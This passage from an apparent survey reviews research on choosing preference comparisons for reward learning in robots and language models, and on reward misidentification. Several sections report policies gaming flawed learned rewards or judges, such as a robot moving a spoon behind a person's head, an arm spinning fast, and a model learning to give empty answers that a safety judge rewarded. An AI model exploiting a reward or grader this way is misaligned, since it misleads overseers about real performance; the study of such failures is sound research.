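where θ is the full set of weights, θ* is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers that says how far to move along each one. The table describing the uncertainty about z has only 40,000 entries.

To choose a pair, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a complete network, and calculates the information gain from the 100 sets of predictions. After the rater answers, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking things like the position of a moving vehicle, updates the best guess for z:

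new guess = old guess + K × (y − p)

Here y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted probability that the rater would pick A. K determines how far the guess moves in each direction, and is large in directions where z is uncertain and a change in z would alter the prediction. The filter also reduces the uncertainty in those directions. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble normally has to retrain on all the answers so far.

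Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, which included running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. In each task, the program could ask for 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Simulated raters gave the answers, with roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. The four rival methods were:

- an ensemble of five networks
- dropout, which makes variants of one network by randomly switching off parts of it
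- the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the best network
- last-layer sampling, which tracks uncertainty only in the network's final layer

The researchers ran every method both with trajectory comparisons chosen by information gain and with comparisons chosen at random. They measured how well each reward model predicted held-out comparisons and averaged the results over the whole run so that early learning counted too.

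| Method | Improvement from information gain over random choice | PreferenceEKF's lead, both using information gain |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |

PreferenceEKF was the best method or tied for best. It was also the fastest, taking 12 minutes, compared with about an hour for the ensemble and 13 hours for last-layer sampling. But choosing the questions contributed almost nothing to its accuracy. The differences in the table imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with chosen questions by about 0.04. Its advantage seems to come from learning more from each answer. Zhou and Biyik suggest that it may overfit less to the eight initial comparisons.

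With simulated raters, selection can help a weaker learner a good deal, as the ensemble's gain of 0.12 shows. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from human crowd workers, selection did not beat random choice for any of the five methods, and none of the models predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers had different preferences, which a single reward could not capture.

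On these tasks, using comparisons more efficiently improved the reward model's predictions but did not clearly improve the robot's behaviour. Policies trained on the rewards from each of the five methods performed about equally well, and they matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

Information gain is an average over the rewards that the model can represent. If none of them is right, choosing questions by information gain can leave out what the robot needs to learn. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a desk, and the rater only cares about keeping it away from a laptop. The reward model has a feature for speed but none for distance from the laptop. If two trajectories differ only in that distance, every reward the model can represent predicts that the rater is equally likely to prefer either one.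 The pair's information gain is 0 bits, the same as for two identical trajectories, so the program would choose any pair with a positive gain first. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* identifies hand-written lists of features as a source of such errors, and proposes learning the features, as well as the reward, from comparisons.

The robot can also become certain of something false. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, "fast" and "slow", and in every pair it shows, each hypothesis gives a 95% chance to the answer it favours. The rater ignores speed, so the faster trajectory has a 50% chance of being chosen. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one hypothesis by 19. After 25 answers, one hypothesis must be ahead because 25 is odd, so the robot will be at least 95% sure of it. In 69% of cases, the lead will be three answers or more, and the robot will be over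 99.9% sure. It will then expect little information from any further pair, so a rule that stops when the expected information doesn't justify another question will end the questioning. If the model allowed a weight of zero on speed, the estimated weight would settle near zero instead, but only if speed and distance were uncorrelated in the pairs.

A more flexible reward model can represent more reward functions, but it needs more data. Bıyık and colleagues noted in 2020 that, in learning from demonstrations, less structured reward functions needed vastly more data than linear ones. PreferenceEKF starts with a flexible network and restricts it to 200 directions, which its standard version derives from only eight comparisons. It cannot represent uncertainty about anything outside those directions. On one walking task, its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies of answers more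 closely than those of the other four methods. This is encouraging, but the test pairs came from the same collection of trajectories as the training pairs, so the result does not show whether the probabilities would match as well on different kinds of trajectories.

Wrong assumptions about how the rater behaves cause a similar problem, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their work on information gain. The pair in the table with predictions of 95% and 5% is expected to yield 0.71 bits. At the 20% error rate estimated earlier for people judging chatbot responses, it would yield only 0.28 bits, and a program that still uses a 5% error rate would become confident too quickly.

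Even when the model can represent the true reward, starting from a bad belief wastes questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that first learn from human demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. A person who demonstrates how to carry a cup may concentrate on the laptop and forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot then starts with a misleading belief about the forgotten feature, and if it chooses questions by standard information gain, it uses the early ones to correct that belief.

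Their program identifies features that the demonstrations taught poorly, erases what the robot believed about them, and sets the weights of features that appear irrelevant close to zero. In simulations, this improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, relative to standard information gain. It also did better than a method that asked about the poorly taught features but left the belief unchanged. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief again led to a better reward, although the researchers told the program which feature the demonstrations had taught poorly. The method still needs a list of features that includes the right ones. When the program mistakenly erased a correct belief, the robot started out worse and needed several answers to recover.

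Including some randomly chosen pairs is an easy precaution. Some of them will differ in distance from the laptop. If the rater's choices depend on distance but the model treats both options as equally likely, its poor predictions will show that something is missing. This check fails if distance always varies together with a feature that the model includes, because the model can then predict the choices for the wrong reason. In later experiments on simulated robots, repeated querying failed to correct a reward that had gone wrong in this way.

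## Two language-model experiments on choosing comparisons

A language model can write a dozen responses for much less than it costs to have a person compare two of them. A program can therefore generate many responses, have a person compare the pair expected to be most informative, and discard the rest. Two teams tested this active selection in 2026 and got different results. Researchers at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a policy trained with 200,000. Researchers at Seoul National University and several other universities found that random pairs did about as well as selected ones, and often better.

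### DeepMind's four algorithms

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been trained on example responses but not on comparisons. The comparisons came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and fitted to human judgements. The rater calculated a reward for each response in a pair, then chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

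The researchers used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as coding, maths and summarising, and kept another 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt produced one comparison, and the comparisons were grouped in batches of 64. In the final test, the simulated rater compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's. The win rate is the average probability the rater gave to the trained policy's response, so a policy that has learned nothing scores 0.5.

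They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF takes all its responses from the starting model, fits a reward model to all the comparisons, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. It trains a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next set of responses.
- Online RLHF adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every batch. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them chosen at random.
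- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, except that the program selects which two of the sixteen responses to compare.

In the two online algorithms, the policy learns from the pairs that the rater saw and, after each batch, from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. The program then repeats this reward-model training of the policy for 64 further prompts without asking the rater. The 64 comparisons thus improve a reward model that immediately scores about 2,000 responses.

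### The term that prevents collapse

To adjust the policy, the program takes a pair of responses and asks the reward model for p, the probability that the first is better. It then raises or lowers the policy's chance of writing the first response in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

and repeats this with the pair reversed. Without ε, a pair with p = 0.73 gives signals of +0.23 for the better response and −0.23 for the worse one. Earlier online methods used signals like these, and their policies improved for a while and then became much worse. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but led to lower win rates. Asghari and colleagues avoided it by adding ε, a small positive number that they call an "affirmative nudge".

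If ε were 0.05, the two signals would be +0.28 and −0.18. This plausibly helps because probability taken from a bad response must move to other responses, possibly even worse ones that nobody has sampled. With the extra term, the upward signals outweigh the downward ones, which should keep the policy closer to responses it has generated.

### Choosing two responses out of sixteen

Sixteen responses can form 120 pairs. To choose a pair, the program uses an ensemble of 100 small networks that share one language model. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member's score includes the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the comparisons. The learning networks can bring the members' scores into agreement where there are many comparisons, while the random networks keep the scores different elsewhere.

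Each of the ensemble's 100 members predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one response to the other, and the program asks the rater about the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Christiano and colleagues used much the same rule for robots, but with an ensemble of only three, and it sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater's choice would show which answer was right.

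### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold gain

Information-directed exploration reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as offline RLHF did with 200,000, and it did not generate more text. The online method generates about 32 responses per comparison, or 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons. Offline RLHF generates about four per comparison, two for the rater and two for training the policy, or 800,000 for 200,000 comparisons.

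The same paper contains a much larger figure, a thousandfold gain, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of each algorithm:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. According to these curves, information-directed exploration with 1 million comparisons would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends to 5 times that number for information-directed exploration and 5,000 times for offline RLHF.

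The projected gain is also very sensitive to the fit. The gain rises from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at 1 million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million would be about 230.

Even the measured tenfold gain combines the effects of online learning and active selection. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, the curves show that periodic and online RLHF both improve on offline RLHF but fall short of information-directed exploration. Online learning and active selection therefore both contribute, but Asghari and colleagues quantify only their combined effect. The periodic RLHF curve cannot be used to separate the two effects at 20,000 comparisons, because the policy does not write new responses until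 25,600.

The gap between online RLHF and information-directed exploration is the better measure of the effect of choosing comparisons, since the two differ in little else. Information-directed exploration has a larger final section in its reward model, but this change did not improve the other algorithms. The gap between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret because online RLHF also has the positive term and trains the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses instead of a random two.

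### Online and offline collection

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of online collection more cleanly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In online DPO, the current policy generates the responses, a rater or program picks the better one in each pair, and training makes that response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a reference model. The researchers always paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest, and varied only how often they replaced the model generating the responses with the latest version of the policy.

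| When a new version of the policy began writing | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| Every 10 training steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model follows instructions, and a version of GPT-4 graded the responses. A different model, the reward model, had ranked the training responses, so the improvement was not limited to scores from the model that supplied the comparisons. For the maths problems, the researchers trained separate models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The benefit of online collection was smaller on these problems but still clear.

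Online collection helps because it reduces the distribution shift between the compared responses and those the current policy generates. The policy that generates responses for comparison doesn't have to be completely up to date, since replacing it every ten steps worked almost as well as replacing it every step.

But online comparisons cover only the policy's own responses, so online preference optimisation cannot by itself find good behaviour that the policy rarely produces (*Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026). A weak model may therefore learn more from other models' responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compares training on these with training on a model's own responses, for three models. Llama-3 learned more from its own responses throughout. Zephyr did so only after a first round of training on other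 models' responses. Phi-2, the least advanced in its training, got slightly worse when it learned from its own responses.

### One simulator to label and to grade

DeepMind's experiment used the same simulated rater for the training comparisons and the win rates, so it measures how fast a policy learns that rater's preferences, including its biases. Suppose the rater added 1 to the reward of any response with a bulleted list. A policy that learned only to add lists would reach a win rate of 0.73 against a starting model that never used them. An algorithm whose policy learned this sooner would appear more sample-efficient.

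Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, as human choices are. This makes the task harder, but the simulator is still easier to learn from than a group of people because it has one fixed reward and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Having people or an unrelated model grade a policy trained on the simulator's choices would be a better test of the tenfold gain.

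### Random pairs in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared selected and random pairs in online DPO, so both had the benefit of online collection. The four models were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (the last part of each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions). They were trained for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF and for general instructions on UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each task. Each combination was run three times with different random seeds.

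The raters were again programs, chosen to differ in quality: DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one with eight billion parameters; Beaver, a reward model designed for safety; and three sizes of GPT-5.

Their selection rule has two stages. For each prompt, the program estimates the entropy of the policy's responses, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses, and keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. From those, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is

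β × log( probability of the response under the policy / its probability under the starting model )

where β is a constant. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more likely. DPO has no separate reward model, so this ratio takes its place.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced this rule to find cases where the policy is confidently wrong, because DPO makes its largest corrections there. With models of about one billion parameters and GPT-4 as the rater, the rule raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average.

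The rule depends on the policy being wrong often. If the difference in implicit reward is 3, the policy gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred. The gradient of the loss with respect to that difference then has size 0.05 if the rater agrees with the prediction and 0.95 if the rater disagrees. If the 95% is accurate, the average size is only about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a pair where the policy gives each response a 50% chance. The average reaches 0.5 only if the policy is wrong half the time. Pairs with a large difference in reward often differ more in their features too, which offsets some of the reduction in gradient size.

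The rule's second stage also has no basis for preferring one pair to another before the first update. At that point the policy and the starting model are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of log 1, or zero.

### Results with selected and random pairs

Oh and colleagues reported results for 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with GPT-5 judges, and selected pairs did in the other 10. The researchers also tested whether training had damaged the models by measuring their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows seven of the combinations.

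| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in accuracy, random (points) | Change in accuracy, selected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.49 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 | 0.72 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
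| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.79 | 0.97 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| General instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.44 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Selection also took far longer, at 181 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, because the program had to write and score many more responses. If people were making the comparisons, three minutes of computing might be worthwhile, but only if it reduced the number of comparisons they had to make. Selection did not consistently reduce that number in this study.

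Oh and colleagues identify one setting in which selection clearly helped: training Gemma-2B for harmlessness with Beaver or DeBERTa as the judge. Training on random pairs lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 or 12 points on average, while training on selected pairs barely lowered it. Results varied widely between runs, however. With Beaver, the standard deviation was 15.9 points, about what one run out of three losing some 30 points would produce. The researchers suggest that selection may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

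Their results on general instructions weaken that explanation. When DeBERTa judged Llama-3.2-3B on that task, the selected pairs led to the collapse and the random pairs did not. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with either kind of pair. Three runs are too few to show whether selection prevents collapses or avoided one by chance on the harmlessness task.

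### Win rates that rise while capability falls

Win rates can be misleading. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, it won 98% of the time according to DeBERTa, but its accuracy on the benchmarks fell by 5.3 points, with little variation between runs. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same judge, gave some irrelevant responses, such as a statement about an election when asked what naphthalene does.

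In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model gradually stopped answering. The researchers checked sixteen responses at several points during training:

| Training steps | Average length (characters) | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 or more | 0 | 16 of 16 |

The win rate rose from 0.50 to more than 0.70 by the end. The safety-focused judge preferred empty responses, perhaps because they cannot contain anything harmful. More comparisons from the same judge would only have reinforced the behaviour.

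A better judge reduced the problem but did not always remove it. With the GPT-5 judges, no average changed by more than about 1.2 points, but Skywork's judgements led to several collapses on general instructions. Whether random or selected pairs look better can also depend on the measure. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, all three models had a higher win rate with random pairs but were 0.2 to 1.1 points more accurate with selected pairs. Asghari and colleagues measured sample efficiency by win rate, which would not reveal a loss of capability that the simulator failed to penalise.

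### ActiveUltraFeedback

A third study found a large benefit from selection, but used a different selection rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 language models from 12 families to write responses to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the program chose two responses, and a large language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instructions. The response with the higher average score counted as the preferred one. An ensemble similar to DeepMind's learned from these comparisons and guided the next choices.

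The researchers then used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on each set of comparisons, and separately fitted a new reward model to each set. They tested the DPO models on maths, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality, and the reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| How the program chose the pair | Responses scored per prompt | DPO model, average gain | Reward model, gain |
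|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from starting scores of 0.506 for the DPO model and 0.290 for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the DPO model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

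InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain under the ensemble, so it is close to DeepMind's rule. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions from the ensemble and compares the best response under one with the best under the other. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier DeepMind study, found that double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than methods without active exploration. That study improved only the reward model, not the language model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling both produced worse DPO models than random choice did.

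The two rules that did well select pairs intended to have a large gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one plausible reward function with the worst response under another. DeltaUCB uses the most optimistic estimate of how likely each response is to beat each other response, and picks the pair with the highest estimate. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better DPO model than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

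The last row of the table complicates the claim that selection saves comparisons. Pairing responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assuming that the larger model's response was better, produced the best DPO model without any comparisons. Much of DPO's improvement may therefore have come from learning to write like strong models and unlike weak ones, rather than from learning what raters prefer. The same data produced the worst reward model, and it did much less well when the researchers replaced DPO with two related training methods. The researchers' own two rules remained among the best with those methods.

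### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. DeepMind's tenfold gain is relative to offline RLHF, while Oh and colleagues compared selected pairs with random pairs from an up-to-date policy. Online collection alone made a large difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, so the two main results were unlikely to agree. But DeepMind's researchers also ran online RLHF with random pairs, and selecting pairs still did better.

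The measure of uncertainty also differs. The implicit reward gives only one number per response and, unlike an ensemble, no indication of how reliable that number is. But a better measure of uncertainty is not enough, because InfoMax used an ensemble and still did worse than random choice with DPO.

The policy's training data seems to matter more. In DPO, the policy trains directly on the pairs that the rater compares. The most informative pair to ask about can be a poor one to train on, such as two mediocre responses that the ensemble can't rank. With a separate reward model, the program can ask about that pair and then train the policy on others. This would explain why InfoMax hurt DPO but not the reward model, and why DeepMind's similar rule worked. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but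 did not come close to online RLHF with a reward model.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combines DPO with a separate ensemble of reward models. The policy generates 20 responses to a prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. If the votes are split, the rater compares two responses. If the votes mostly agree, the ensemble does the comparison itself, using a pair it is confident about. The policy learns from both kinds of comparison, but the ensemble learns only from the rater's, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

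On AlpacaEval, which used a different judge from the one in training, Llama-3-8B reached 44.4% with the method and 18,300 comparisons, against 40.5% with ordinary online DPO and 38,400. The 8B result comes from a single run. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 15.3% over three runs of the method with 31,500 comparisons, against 12.9% in one run of online DPO with 64,000. The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with the same share of prompts sent to the rater, but chosen at random. Random choice gave a lower average win rate at every number of comparisons, which suggests that the method's choice of prompts helped. This test does not show whether its choice of pairs helped, because the program selected the pairs in both versions.

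Selecting comparisons well may not require a separate reward model, however. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) improved ordinary DPO by choosing all the pairs before collecting any comparisons. They generated a large pool of responses and calculated how precisely each possible set of pairs would determine the policy's parameters, giving more weight to errors that would make the final policy worse. This extends the Fisher information calculation for linear rewards. On film reviews and HH-RLHF, their method needed fewer comparisons than common selection rules. DPO can benefit from selection, then, even if the rule Oh and colleagues tested helped little.

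Model size explains little of the difference in results. DeepMind found a benefit from selecting pairs with a policy of nine billion parameters, and Singhal and colleagues found one with one billion, while Oh and colleagues' largest policy had seven billion. Oh and colleagues suggest that models with strong pretraining need only a little guidance, so almost any pair of responses will do. If so, selecting pairs should help larger models less, but DeepMind found a benefit with the largest model in any of these experiments. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

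## Three simulated robots that learned the wrong reward

Most of the experiments so far measured how quickly a reward model improves as raters answer more questions. But a reward model can stay wrong even when the comparisons are plentiful and free of errors. Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of this failure, reward misidentification, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022, published 2023). They used three simulated tasks:

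- Reacher: an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target.
- Feeding: a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth.
- Itch scratching: a robot arm has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

Each task came with a hand-written reward, which the researchers treated as the true one. They trained an expert policy on it, then recorded the expert with anywhere from none to all of its actions chosen at random, so the trajectories ranged from skilled to useless. A program compared every pair among 324 trajectories, 52,326 pairs in all, and always chose the one with the higher true reward. The researchers fitted a neural network to these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

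| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new trajectories.

Poor policy training does not explain these failures, because in all three tasks the failed policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124 in feeding, for example). If the training algorithm had simply missed the best behaviour, the failed policy would have scored lower. With the full dataset, this happened for HalfCheetah, a running robot (191 against 816), so the researchers attributed that failure to the training algorithm.

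The dataset also contains less information than its size suggests. The program made no mistakes, so all 52,326 answers follow from a single ranking of 324 trajectories, which takes only about 2,240 bits to specify.

### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, the learned reward function rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. Most of the training trajectories had approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned to favor a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth when it should have favored a smaller absolute distance.

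In a simplified version, let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth in metres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d.

| Position of the spoon | d | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Close in front | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
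| Far behind the head | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so no number of comparisons there could distinguish them. At 0.3 behind the head, the learned reward is +0.3, higher than its value of 0 at the mouth, and it keeps rising as the spoon moves further away.

A few trajectories that overshoot the mouth would hardly affect the test accuracy. Suppose 2% of the test comparisons are between a spoon in front of the mouth and a spoon behind it, with the same range of distances on both sides. The learned reward always favours the spoon behind, so it is wrong in half of these comparisons. If it is right in all the others, its overall accuracy is 99%.

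This failure comes from a gap in what the training comparisons covered. The spoon's position does determine the reward, so it is not a spurious feature, but the reward model learned the wrong function of it. Adding comparisons with the spoon behind the head would fix this.

### The spinning arm and the flailing arm

In the reacher task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints, but the reward model also received other inputs, including the joints' angular velocity. In the training data, faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward. The model therefore gave velocity a small positive weight, which greatly increased the predicted reward once the policy reached speeds far above those in the data.

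Angular velocity is a spurious feature here. Removing all inputs that did not affect the true reward greatly improved the robot's behaviour, which got worse as the researchers left more of them in. In the feeding task, removing such inputs did not help, because the main error involved an input that the reward model needed. In the reacher task, the most useful extra comparisons would have been between a fast spin that misses the target and a slow movement that reaches it.

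In the itch-scratching task, the reward model had several faults. It gave weight to the movement of two joints, which made the robot turn the end of its arm in circles near the itch, and it confused signed with absolute distance. But the robot still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right area, had moved far enough since the last contact and did not press too hard. The reward model had all this information but did not learn to combine it. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

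### More data, larger networks and worse answers

The researchers repeated the main experiment with fewer trajectories. The table gives the success rate with the learned reward, followed by test accuracy in brackets.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.04 (0.94) | 0.05 (0.96) | 0.10 (0.97) |
| Feeding | 0.06 (0.89) | 0.44 (0.96) | 0.60 (0.98) |
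| Itch scratching | 0.00 (0.87) | 0.00 (0.92) | 0.01 (0.93) |

More data helped substantially only in feeding, perhaps because a larger dataset included more trajectories that went past the mouth. Performance also improved steadily with network size only in feeding, and only with the full dataset. In reacher, performance rose at first as networks grew, then fell below that of the smallest network.

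To imitate human raters, the researchers gave the comparison program one fault at a time. It chose randomly with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model, gave less weight to the early part of each trajectory, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or answered wrongly 10% of the time. The policies became much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. With random choices or skipped pairs, it was at least as high as with perfect answers. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

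Another test removed the inputs that described what had happened to the food. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success in feeding fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, apparently because this test used a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without these inputs, so they were needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. The reward model compensated for their absence partly by giving weight to a joint angle and other spurious features.

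### Why closeness on the training data did not predict behaviour

Tien and colleagues also used a distance called EPIC to measure how far each learned reward was from the true one. EPIC removes certain differences that cannot change which policy is best, then measures how closely the two rewards correlate over a chosen set of situations. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent over those situations, and 1 means they are opposed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which proposed EPIC, found that the distance predicted how well a policy trained on a learned reward would do, even in a new environment.

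| Reward model | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on situations reached during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Random errors in answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food inputs removed | 0.684 | 0.699 |

In the first two pairs of rows, the reward that was closer to the true one on the training data was further from it where the policy went. The spoon example shows how this can happen, since the true and learned rewards correlate perfectly in front of the face but are exactly opposed behind the head. Removing the food inputs was an exception. It made the reward poor everywhere, so the problem was visible in the distance on the training data.

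A small EPIC distance would not guarantee good behaviour even if it were measured on the right situations. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance puts no useful limit on how much of the achievable reward a policy may lose.

### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Because the policies failed by reaching situations outside the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for doing so. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish situations in that data from those a policy reached, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policies became even worse, apparently because they found behaviour that the discriminator misjudged.

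The discriminator did not change during policy training, so it had no chance to learn about new behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept retraining theirs alongside the policy. They start from a base policy and a proxy reward, meaning one that only approximates the true reward, and prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

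Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between the two rewards over the base policy's behaviour, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from that behaviour. If χ² is 4, the situations the new policy reaches are, on average, five times as common under it as under the base policy. If r is also 0.9, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that reaches situations the base policy never reaches.

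In a simulation of insulin treatment, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. Training with a penalty on unfamiliar combinations of situation and action gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward itself. Penalising only unusual actions, as RLHF normally does, gave no improvement over the base policy. This comparison is good evidence that a penalty can work, but most of the proxies were hand-written rewards, and the results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward.

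### Asking again during training

Tien and colleagues' other remedy was to collect comparisons from the policy as it learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and adjusted both the reward model and the policy. The policy still behaved poorly, even though test error stayed very low. They called this a preliminary exploration. They started from a reward that had already gone wrong and did not select the most informative pairs.

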